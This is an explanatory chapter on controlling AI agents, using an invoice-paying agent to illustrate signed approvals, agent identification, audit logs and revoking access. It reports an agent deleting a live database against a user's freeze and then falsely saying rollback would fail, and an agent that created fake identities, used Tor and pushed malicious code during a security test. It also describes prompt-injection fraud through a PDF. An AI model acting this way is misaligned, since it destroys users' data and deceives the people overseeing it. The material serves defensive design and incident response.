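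A reviewer like Anthropic's could easily miss the fraud against the invoice agent. It does not read what tools return, so it cannot tell whether an account number came from the supplier record or the fraudster's PDF, and the €1,900 payment would appear to fit the manager's instruction to pay matching invoices. Referring doubtful cases to a person does not fully solve this problem. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who still approved them 46% of the time.

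### Approval for one exact operation

Even a careful decision gives little protection if the agent can use the approval for something else. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol that ties an approval to one exact operation. An intermediary called the custodian keeps the bank key. A €1,240 payment would work like this:

1. The agent sends the custodian a description of the operation: pay €1,240 to supplier 4471's account for invoice 1017, once, within ten minutes.
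2. The custodian adds a random number that it will accept only once, and sends both to the manager's device.
3. The device displays the operation. If the manager agrees, the device signs a fingerprint of the operation and the random number.
4. The device sends the signature to the custodian, along with a key that unlocks the stored bank key.
5. The custodian checks the random number, the expiry time and the signature. It then makes the payment and tells the agent the result.

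The device signs this value:

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here, o is the operation, r is the random number, H is a function that produces a fingerprint, and ‖ joins pieces of data. The label marks the purpose of the signature. If the agent changes the amount to €1,900, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. If the agent resubmits the old approval, the custodian refuses it because r has already been used.

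The protocol assumes that the manager's device displays the whole operation correctly. The device and the custodian must also encode the operation in exactly the same way. If two different payments could have the same encoding, the manager might approve one while the custodian made the other. SUDP also allows standing approvals with unlimited uses, which Yu and colleagues intend for low-risk actions such as reading an inbox. A standing approval for payments would bring back much of the original danger.

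SUDP cannot tell whether the manager should have agreed. If the manager approves a payment to the fraudster's account, the signature is valid.

A false description can also defeat other checks. An unrelated system, also called *Janus* (2026), ties approvals to the exact proposal the reviewer received. In tests with a loan agent, a simulated reviewer who approved everything let through 41 loans that the agent had declared to be over its limit. A fixed rule refused all 41, but it allowed seven others to be paid because the agent had declared less than the amount requested. For invoices, the approval screen should show the amount and account from the payment itself, rather than the agent's summary, next to the purchase order and supplier record.

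### When the agent asks for a password

NIST warns that an agent could use MCP's elicitation feature to collect passwords. A manager who is used to answering an agent's requests may also answer one for a password, which adds to the danger. If a malicious PDF caused the invoice agent to ask the manager to "confirm" a banking password, the agent could use it to get around its €2,000 limit.

None of the approval methods described here requires the manager to tell the agent a secret. The company can send approval requests through a separate app, so that a message in the agent's chat window can't pass for one. It can also block elicitation forms that ask for a password, although a filter may miss a request for one made in ordinary conversation.

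### Approvals for the invoice agent

The payment system should apply its fixed limits first, so the manager never has to consider a payment that breaks them. It should then send payments to new payees and payments above €1,000 to the manager's phone, each as a separate request to sign. Each request should include any recent warehouse messages about the order, since these may be the only sign that the goods arrived broken. If the manager doesn't answer, the payment waits.

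The company can test the manager's attention much as Anthropic tested its paid testers. Every two weeks, it could add a fake request for an obviously bad payment, which the payment system will never carry out. At four real requests a day, the manager would get one fake for every 40 real ones. A manager who approves the fakes is probably approving real fraud too, and the company should then lower the agent's limits or give the approval job to someone with more time.

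## Getting access to services that belong to others

Supplier 4471 posts its invoices on a customer portal instead of emailing them, and a clerk logs in every Friday to download them. The finance manager would like the invoice agent to take over this job. The clerk's account can open the invoices, and the company's own rules allow the change. But the portal belongs to the supplier, whose terms of use may prohibit automated access.

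Inside the company, the agent's authority was the overlap of what the user may do (U), what the user granted (G), what the agent may hold (A) and what the organisation allows (O). A service that belongs to someone else adds a fifth condition, S, for what its owner lets agents do:

E = U ∩ G ∩ A ∩ O ∩ S

If the owner of a service refuses all agents, a company's agent has no permissions there, whatever the company has decided. People disagree about whether the owner should have this power. Some argue that an agent is like a browser, and that a customer who may read a page may choose the software to read it with. Others argue that the owner may decide which software to let in, because the owner pays for the servers and deals with the fraud. A middle position would give access to agents that identify themselves and meet certain conditions.

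### Authority that comes from the account holder

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue that an agent logging in for a customer differs from a rival business seeking access to a platform for its own purposes, because the agent claims no right of its own and its authority derives from the account holder's. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has.

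The user must be able to withdraw the right. The agent acts as the user's representative without becoming a new account owner, and it cannot do anything the user could not. The right covers only how the user exercises a privilege, by hand or through software. It does not permit anyone to evade payment security, ignore rate limits or defeat CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

The argument is persuasive for the supplier's portal. If the clerk may download 12 invoices on a Friday, the supplier seems to lose nothing when the agent downloads the same 12. But the clerk's privileges come from a contract with the supplier. If that contract says only a person may log in, the clerk has no right to log in by software and can't pass that right to the agent. An agent whose authority derives from the user's can have no more authority than the user, but it may have less, since authority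 can shrink whenever someone passes it on.

Zhang and Xu therefore rely on an economic argument about who should control this choice. Suppose the company spends €10,000 adapting its agent to the portal, and the agent then saves €15,000 of clerks' time. Once the company has spent the money, the supplier can demand a share of the savings by threatening to block the agent. If they split the €15,000 equally, the company keeps €7,500 and is €2,500 worse off than if it had done nothing. A company that foresees this problem, which economists call hold-up, will not adapt the agent, even though the project would have produced a net gain of €5,000.

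Taking away the supplier's veto solves the hold-up but lets the company run agents that harm the supplier. Suppose a careless agent overloads the portal and costs the supplier €8,000. The company would still gain €5,000 by running it, although the two businesses together would lose €3,000. Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation", in which a platform must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard for authorisation, security, record-keeping and rate limits, and may refuse the rest. If meeting the standard cost the company €2,000 and prevented the damage, the company would gain €3,000 and the supplier would lose nothing.

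Their formal model leads to the same three results, but their simulations are also illustrations and contain no estimates from a real dispute. They accept that platform control may be better where other people's privacy or the security of the system matters most. It also matters who writes the standard, because a platform that wrote its own could set conditions that no competitor's agent would meet.

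### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The best-known dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) traced the conflict to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which made returns difficult. This would fail Zhang and Xu's test, because the agent was not using the customer's own account. Kaba wrote that Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

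Comet's agent appeared in the store the following summer. Amazon says Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a short line of text called a user-agent string, but any program can send another program's string. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string to avoid the block.

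Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

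| Date (2026) | What the courts did | Could Comet's agent shop on Amazon? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | A district judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued | Yes, because the judge delayed the order for a week |
| By 17 March | The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold | Yes |
| 4 August | Three appeals judges cancelled the order and sent the case back | Yes |
| 10 September | The appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon | Yes |

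The district judge had called the decision close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer's consent to the access does not replace the shop's consent.

The appeals court decided the case on the narrower question of whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that it probably had not. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation, so the Assistant itself could not be responsible. The user's browser exchanged data with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers communicated only with the user's computer. The user therefore accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. The court took its technical description from a brief by the Electronic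 Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others who supported Perplexity.

An earlier decision by the same court gave Amazon some support. The court had found Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media contacts, liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed there was access without discussing the question. He also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a related concern, raised in a brief, that this reading would deter journalists and researchers who use automated tools.

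The result depends heavily on where the agent runs. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could instead be seen as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a wire report on Stockopedia. That comparison would fit much better if the agent's browser ran in its maker's data centre, because the maker's computers would then contact Amazon directly. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable on different facts, and said the ruling did not create a general legal regime for agents.

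Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the August ruling, but the court refused in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and it now relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The rulings so far concern a temporary order, and none finally decides whether Perplexity broke the law.

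### What a shop can still refuse

The August ruling limits one of Amazon's legal options, but it does not require Amazon to give agents access. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept. It can also block software it detects.

In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop received a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Constantin reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

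Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all of their pages. The file addresses each visitor by the name in its user-agent string, and compliance is voluntary. According to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, the file did not help Amazon block Meta's Muse because Muse had no name of its own for Amazon to list.

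Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon has a reasonable interest in knowing when software is using a customer's account, particularly since Kaba could cite reports that Comet's agent was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing. But Amazon also sells AI agents, and it complains that other companies' agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

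Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves also gives their makers a reason to disguise them. Smith observed that an honest user-agent string would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant. If agents that identify themselves are blocked while those posing as Chrome get in, honest makers are at a disadvantage. This is the best argument for certified delegation, because a certified agent would get something in return for identifying itself.

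The company with the invoice agent has an easier solution. It can ask the supplier for a separate portal account for the agent and written permission to use it. If the agent logs in as the clerk against the portal's terms, the supplier may close the clerk's account, and then the clerk won't be able to download invoices either.

### The Doubao phone

A dispute in China shows that control of the device may do little to give an agent access to other companies' services. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a Nubia phone made by ZTE. Users could ask for something in ordinary speech, and the assistant would read the screen and tap through other apps to carry out the request.

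Android normally prevents one app from tapping buttons in another. The assistant used INJECT_EVENTS, a permission available only to software that the phone's maker has approved at the system level. ByteDance said that users had to authorise this and that a person had to take over for sensitive steps such as payments.

Within two days, Tencent's messaging and payment app WeChat had logged some users out or blocked them from logging in. ByteDance then withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Tencent said the assistant might have triggered its existing security checks. Users also reported restrictions in the payment app Alipay, the shopping app Taobao and several banking apps. On 5 December, ByteDance announced limits on using the assistant in financial apps, in some games and to collect the rewards that apps offer to active users.

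The user had agreed and the phone's maker had granted the permission, but the accounts were on the servers of other companies, which could refuse service without going to court. Comet's maker could at least release a new version to get around a barrier. Doubao's maker backed down, perhaps because its users risked losing an account they needed for everyday payments.

The apps had some good reasons for caution. A bank's fraud checks may treat taps by software as a sign that a thief has taken over the phone, and WeChat conversations, like Signal's, include other people who may not have consented to an agent's access. But ByteDance and Tencent are also competitors. Zhang and Xu point out that the same technical restriction can protect users and exclude a rival, so its purpose can't be inferred from the restriction alone.

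### How an agent signs its requests

A user-agent string is only a claim. Web Bot Auth, a method that engineers from Cloudflare and Google brought to the IETF in 2025, lets an agent's operator support the claim with a digital signature. It builds on an existing IETF standard for signing web requests. For the invoice agent, it would work as follows:

1. The company generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on its own website.
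2. When the agent wants a page from the supplier's portal, its software lists the parts of the request to sign. These include the portal's name and the address of the company's key file.
3. The software adds the current time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a tag showing that this is a Web Bot Auth signature.
4. It signs all of this with the private key and sends the signature with the request.
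5. The portal fetches the public key from the company's website, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
6. The portal checks that the signature matches, that it has not expired and that it names this portal and not some other site.
7. The portal then applies its own rules for this operator. It might allow 100 pages an hour, or refuse.

In simplified form, the additions to the request look like this:

```
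Signature-Agent: agents.company.example
Signature-Input: portal name, Signature-Agent;
                 created 09:14:00; expires 09:15:00;
                 key 7f3a; tag web-bot-auth
Signature:       (the signed value)
```

A fraudster can copy the company's name into a request but cannot produce the signature without the private key. However, the signature need not cover the particular page or the contents of a form, so someone who intercepted a signed request could attach its signature to a different request to the same portal until 09:15. The operator can prevent this by signing more of the request, or by including a random number that the portal accepts only once.

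The signature identifies the operator that published the key. It does not show which customer the agent works for or whether that customer consented, so the agent still has to log in. It also does not show whether the agent will behave well. An operator can sign for all its users with one key, which avoids much of the privacy loss from giving each person's agent a public name.

Several large companies adopted the method early. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since its launch in July 2025. By the end of that year, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud division, which filter traffic for other companies' websites, could check such signatures. Amazon's cloud division had also begun offering developers an agent browser that signs its requests. This support makes it easy for a website to check signatures, but each website still has to decide what a signed agent may do; Amazon's shop, for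 example, could verify an agent's signature and still block the agent.

### Proving that someone authorised a purchase

A shop that admits an agent also risks the customer later denying the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations, addresses this with signed statements called mandates.

Suppose the finance manager asks an agent to buy printer toner from a web shop. In the original version of AP2, a purchase with the manager present works like this:

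1. The agent chooses the toner, and the shop prepares a cart with the product, the price of €180 and the delivery address.
2. The shop signs the cart, which commits it to those terms.
3. The manager's device displays the cart. If the manager agrees, the device signs it with a key that the agent cannot use. The result is a cart mandate.
4. The agent passes the cart mandate to the shop. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.
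5. If the manager later disputes the purchase, the shop can produce a signature over the exact product and price.

The method resembles the signed approvals a company can use for its own payments, but here the shop and the bank can also check the evidence, so neither has to trust the agent's account of what the manager wanted.

The evidence is weaker when the manager is away, because the manager signs an intent mandate before the agent selects a product. The mandate might be for "black toner for the office printer, up to €200, before Friday". If the agent buys a cartridge for €195 that does not fit the printer, the mandate proves that the manager set a limit of €200 but not that the manager chose this cartridge. Someone still has to decide whether the agent followed the instruction and, if it did not, who is liable for the cost.

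Like any signed approval, a mandate is valid even if the manager was misled, for example by a dishonest listing for counterfeit toner. AP2 makes accepting agents less risky for shops that are already willing, but it does not force any shop to deal with them.

### Agents that do not cooperate

All these methods work only if the agent's operator wants to identify it. The supplier's portal has to accept unsigned requests because the ordinary browsers people use don't sign them. A hostile agent can therefore leave out the signature and imitate a person. Signatures help a website give honest agents more access, but do little to keep hostile ones out.

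An agent may also hide its identity when its operator never intended it to. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a difficult cybersecurity exercise. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

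The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. These counts do not measure how often agents would do this in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual. The agents had open internet access, the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, and in some runs faulty instructions made it seem that the task could only be completed by going beyond its intended scope.

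The faulty instructions do not fully explain the agent's behavior, because in some runs it did the same thing even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told it to deceive people or forbidden it to do so. AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

This agent had a known and responsible operator. GitHub, which hosted the project, could have traced the agent's web requests to AISI if the institute had signed them outside the agent's control. But the agent did part of its work over the anonymity network Tor, and requests sent that way could have gone unsigned. An operator who promises that its agents will identify themselves must therefore also control their network connections. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action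 during a test. The invoice agent's proxy already controls its connections by limiting the agent to a few listed addresses. The proxy should also block the agent from registering new accounts on the supplier's portal.

The service cannot assume that operators will do this. It could demand proof that each account belongs to a different person, but honest users would lose their privacy. It can also judge requests without relying on who is asking. The maintainer did not need to know that the accounts were fake to refuse the code. The supplier can limit how many invoices any account may download in an hour, and call a known contact before changing a customer's details, whether the request seems to come from a clerk or an agent.

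## Recording actions and withdrawing access

A supplier phones the company to say that €1,240 for invoice 1017 never arrived. The finance manager is on leave, the copy of the invoice agent that handled the payment stopped running weeks ago, and the auditor who takes the call has never used the system. The auditor has to work out what happened from the log. If the agent was at fault, somebody also has to cut off its access, including any access it passed on to other programs.

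### One payment in the log

An entry for the payment could look like this:

```
entry       88213
time        2026-10-09 09:21:07
agent       invoice-agent, run 3, model version 12
user        finance-manager
delegation  finance-manager to invoice-agent (grant 311)
operation   pay EUR 1,240 to supplier 4471, account
            ending 0932, for invoice 1017
sources     amount: order 6120; account: supplier record;
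            invoice: PDF with fingerprint 9b02...
rules       version 8: payment limit passed; daily limit
            passed; new-account limit does not apply
approval    finance-manager, signed 09:20:51, this payment only
result      bank accepted, reference 77-4410
previous    3fa9...
hash        c41e...
```

The run number identifies the copy of the agent that made the payment. The entry gives the version of the rules because the company may have changed its limits since October. The fingerprint lets the auditor confirm that the PDF in the archive is the file the agent received, including the white text.

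The delegation line has one link because the invoice agent made the payment itself. When the PDF subagent opens the invoice, the document store should write an entry with a second link, from the invoice agent to the subagent. The run number connects the two entries.

The payment system should log the agent's payments itself, in a place where the agent cannot change the entries. It should record each payment before it contacts the bank and add the result afterwards. If the system crashes in between, the auditor will find a payment with an unknown outcome, which somebody can check with the bank.

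The log should also record refused requests. If a limit on payments to new accounts blocks a series of payments to a fraudster, the refusals may be the earliest sign of the fraud.

### Detecting changes to the log

An administrator who had helped a fraudster might later edit the account number in entry 88213. The last two lines of the entry make such a change detectable. They contain hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that the manager's device signs when approving a payment. The system computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

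h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i)

As before, H produces the fingerprint and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If the administrator edits entry 88213, it no longer matches its fingerprint. If the administrator replaces that fingerprint too, it no longer matches the copy in entry 88214. Updating that copy causes the same mismatch with the next entry, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator with full control of the log could change an entry and recompute every later hash. The company can make this detectable by sending the latest hash to an outside accountant each evening. One hash a day covers all 40 payments, because changing any of them would alter it.

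*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) applies the same idea to a list of withdrawn permissions. Its log publishes signed checkpoints, each containing the number of entries so far, a hash of the history and the hash of the previous checkpoint. A service that has received one checkpoint will reject a later log that is shorter or has a different history. The count matters because deleting the last few entries of a simple chain leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent.

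Hashes can't show that a log entry was true when the system wrote it. An attacker who controls the payment system when it records a payment can add a false entry to the hash chain. The chain also won't include payments made through a system that keeps no log.

### What the agent says about its own actions

The auditor could also ask the agent why it made a payment. The agent would give a fluent answer, but a language model composes it when asked, from whatever text it has at that moment. A new copy of the agent may have no record of the October payment and guess. The original copy may still have the fraudster's notice in its text and answer that "the supplier confirmed its new account". The payment system's entry is much better evidence because it contains the values the system acted on.

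The agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. If the agent mentions new bank details, the auditor knows to look for them in the PDF. The company should keep the transcript, but treat the explanation as a claim that somebody has to check.

A case from July 2025 shows how misleading such statements can be. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Although Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

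The agent could do this because it had permission to change live data. Replit did not yet automatically separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a chat, and no software outside the model enforced it.

Much of what the public knows about what happened comes from screenshots of the agent's messages that Lemkin posted online. The agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked" and run a destructive command. A database log could show which command ran, when, and under which account, but nothing could confirm that the agent panicked.

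The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. A user who trusted the agent's claim might have given up on the records or spent days rebuilding them by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation is the stronger remedy because it removes the access the agent misused, and so doesn't depend on the agent understanding or remembering its instructions.

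### The AUDIT session at the IETF

The invoice agent's log is fairly easy to design because one company controls all the systems that write to it. When an agent works across several companies, each keeps its own log in its own format, and an investigator may be unable to connect the entries. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on this problem in May 2026.

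The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) argues that existing audit tools often record isolated events without showing who delegated what, what the user intended or how the agent's authorization changed. Under the proposed design, each system would produce its own audit records and pass along enough context to connect them, so that an investigator could trace an action back through the chain of delegation to the user's request. Systems could also provide evidence of which software was running, and receipts from a separate log that make it harder to hide or replace a record later.

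The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, but Flanagan reports that a "Birds of a Feather" session on AUDIT took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a problem is clear enough, and interests enough people, to justify a working group. The session could not create the group, which is up to the IETF's steering group, or approve an AUDIT standard for companies to adopt.

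Soon after the proposal, Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a credential outside OAuth, such as a cookie or an API key. The invoice agent could easily run into this problem on a supplier's portal. If it downloads invoices through an ordinary web session, the portal's log may contain only a customer account and a session number, and not the manager or the agent's task. The company would have to record the session number in its own log to connect the portal's entries to the manager and the task.

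Connecting the records also adds to the privacy risk that Flanagan describes, but the company doesn't have to share every detail with every service. The supplier could store a reference number for the payment, and the company could keep the manager's name and the reason for the payment in its own log and disclose them if there is a dispute.

### Four steps to cut off an agent

Suppose the log shows that the invoice agent has started paying a fraudster. Disabling its account is an obvious response, but it leaves several things running. The company has to take four steps:

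1. Disable the agent's identity. The servers that issue credentials will then refuse it new ones, but tokens it already has may work until they expire.
2. Revoke the tokens. This takes effect immediately at services that check each token with the server that issued it. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will go on accepting them.
3. Stop the agent's processes, including any it has started. A process may have an open connection that the payment system checked at the beginning and does not check again.
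4. Cancel queued actions. If the agent scheduled a payment for 18:00, the payment system will send it even though the agent is no longer running.

The order of steps for withdrawing an agent's access depends on where the harm is happening. If an agent is sending money, an administrator should first block it at the payment system, where one setting can refuse all its requests. The other steps can follow a few minutes later. The administrator should freeze the virtual machine instead of deleting it, because its memory and files may show what misled the agent.

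Deciding what to do with queued payments takes some judgement. If 12 are scheduled for 18:00 and one is going to the fraudster, cancelling all 12 makes the company late in paying 11 honest suppliers. The company can instead hold them while a clerk compares each one with the supplier's earlier account details, which takes perhaps an hour.

These steps are slow if nobody knows what access the agent has. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, recommends listing a system's service accounts, API keys, delegation tokens and trusted connections before anything goes wrong. Saul also suggests a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without stopping essential work, and the consequences of doing nothing. Isolating the invoice agent causes little disruption because a clerk can pay the day's invoices by hand. A company whose agent schedules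 hospital operations would need a more careful plan.

### How long access can outlast its withdrawal

Short-lived tokens limit the damage if a service isn't notified of a revocation, but delegation can extend access beyond the lifetime of a single token. Suppose the invoice agent can pass authority to a scheduling agent, which can pass it to a third agent that sends transfers to the bank. Each token lasts ten minutes. The company disables the invoice agent at 10:00, just after it has received a new token. The authorization server won't renew that token, but still lets its holder exchange it for a token for the next agent.

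If every exchange produces a fresh ten-minute token, each agent can wait until its own token is about to expire before passing access on:

| Token held by | Latest expiry if each exchange gives a fresh ten minutes | Latest expiry if no token may outlive its parent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 10:10 | 10:10 |
| Scheduling agent | Almost 10:20 | 10:10 |
| Transfer agent | Almost 10:30 | 10:10 |

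The transfer agent can therefore keep sending money for almost 30 minutes after the company has withdrawn the invoice agent's access. In general, *n* agents with tokens that last *L* minutes can keep access for up to *n* × *L* minutes. If agents can start new subagents without limit, *n* has no maximum, and a determined or badly confused agent could keep its access indefinitely.

The server can fix this by copying the parent's expiry time into each new token, or by choosing an earlier one. All access then ends by 10:10, however long the chain is. But an agent late in the chain may receive a token with only seconds left and fail halfway through its work. It then has to go back to the start of the chain for new authority. The company wants this after a revocation, but it is inconvenient during an ordinary task.

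The company could avoid the ten-minute delay by making the payment system check the token with the authorization server at every request. At 40 payments a day, this would add almost no load, but no payment could go out while the authorization server was down.

### Subagents that several agents share

Withdrawing access is harder when two agents use the same subagent. Suppose the invoice agent and the expenses agent both send PDFs to one reading subagent, which passes difficult pages to a translation agent. The company then withdraws the invoice agent's right to use the reading subagent. A system that cut off every agent below the invoice agent would stop both the reading subagent and the translation agent, and staff would stop getting their expenses back. A system that kept the reading subagent running because another agent used it would be correct in this case, but not if the expenses agent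 had also lost its access.

VERA's rule is that an agent should lose access only if every route by which it received authority depended on the delegation the company has withdrawn. Liu and colleagues draw the agents as points and the delegations as arrows, starting from parties that everyone trusts. For a graph G and a withdrawn arrow e, the agents that lose access are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

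Here reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached by following the arrows, and the backslash means "without", so T contains the agents that had authority before the change but not after it. After the company removes the arrow from the invoice agent to the reader, both the reader and the translator can still be reached through the expenses agent. No agent loses access, so T is empty.

The graph has to be specific to one permission. Otherwise the reader's right to open expense claims could preserve its right to open invoices, which the company meant to withdraw.

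When the company withdraws several delegations at once, the software has to remove all the arrows together before it works out which agents still have access. If the company removes both arrows to the reader during an emergency, the reader and the translator should lose access. But a program that checks the arrows one at a time will not cut off either agent, because removing one arrow alone leaves the other route open. In tests on random graphs by Liu and colleagues, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

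The researchers also recorded 500 runs of workflows in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. They chose 320 withdrawals that affected an agent with another valid source of authority. VERA kept all 320 agents working, while a rule that cuts off everything downstream stopped every one. Revoking access only inside each organisation's own systems missed agents in all 880 cases where access had passed to another organisation. The company would have the same problem if its translation agent belonged to an outside firm.

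These workflows were designed for the tests, so the counts do not measure how often companies will encounter the problem. Sharing seems common, though. The researchers extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 third-party applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a component with more than one parent. But the graphs show how the programs were structured, not recorded delegations.

VERA lets an outside firm check a withdrawal without contacting the company's server. Each organisation signs the delegations it makes, and the organisation that runs the receiving agent signs a list of the delegations the agent has accepted, so leaving a valid delegation out of the evidence produces a mismatch. In tests with 2,000 agents, checking the evidence took less than half a second, and a service has to check it only when a revocation arrives. The scheme fails if an organisation signs contradictory statements.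 It also assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so it would need a different rule for a subagent that may act only with the consent of two departments.

It also does not deliver notice of a revocation. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how much an agent can still do after a revocation by adding the token's lifetime to the delivery time and multiplying the sum by the agent's rate of work. With ten-minute tokens, a one-minute delivery time and one payment a minute, the invoice agent could attempt 11 more payments, although its daily limit would stop it after ten payments of €2,000 each.

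### Agents whose sponsor has left

If the finance manager leaves and nobody takes over as sponsor, the invoice agent keeps running, but some of its controls stop working without anyone noticing. Requests to approve payments above €1,000 go to a phone that nobody answers, so those payments wait and the suppliers complain. Smaller payments to existing suppliers continue because they need no approval. No sponsor is checking the log for duplicates, so a second copy of a €600 invoice sent by a fraudster could go unnoticed.

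The company can connect its list of agents to the procedure for departing staff. Before the finance manager's last day, the procedure identifies every agent the manager sponsors and prompts the company to find a replacement sponsor. The new sponsor should have to accept the job, since after an automatic transfer the manager's boss may be listed as sponsor without actually supervising the agent. If nobody accepts by the last day, the system suspends the agent and a clerk takes over its invoices.

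Suspending an agent is safer than deleting it. The agent may be the only system doing a necessary task, such as paying the electricity bill, and an administrator can restart a suspended agent within minutes. If nobody asks about the suspended agent for several months, an administrator can retire it.

Any authority the agent held on the manager's behalf should end when the manager leaves the job, even if a new sponsor takes over the same day. The new sponsor can make new grants based on their own permissions. Authority that came from the company can continue, but the change of sponsor is a good time to check whether the agent still needs it.

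An agent can lose its sponsor when that person leaves or changes departments, or when companies merge. The system could therefore ask each sponsor every three months to confirm that the agent is still needed, and suspend the agent if the sponsor doesn't reply. Sponsors with dozens of agents will probably confirm them all without looking, much as people approve an agent's requests, so the system should show them something specific about each agent, such as what it spent that quarter.

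### NIST's guidance on rogue agents

On 3 December 2026, TechRadar published *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by Parnes (2026). The "script" is most likely *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance issued in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It could also be a November report on a NIST workshop, but that report collects participants' views and plans for future work and does not set out a procedure.

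The October guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although the agencies say it may also suit companies that use them. It has ten practices in five stages, and a company could apply them to the invoice agent roughly as follows:

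| Stage | Practices in the guidance | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready | Set payment limits and rehearse cutting the agent off |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors | Send an alert when the system refuses several payments |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity | Freeze the virtual machine, copy the log and hold queued payments |
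| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Correct the rule that failed and repeat the attack as a test |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly | Tell the bank and the supplier, and report the fraud |

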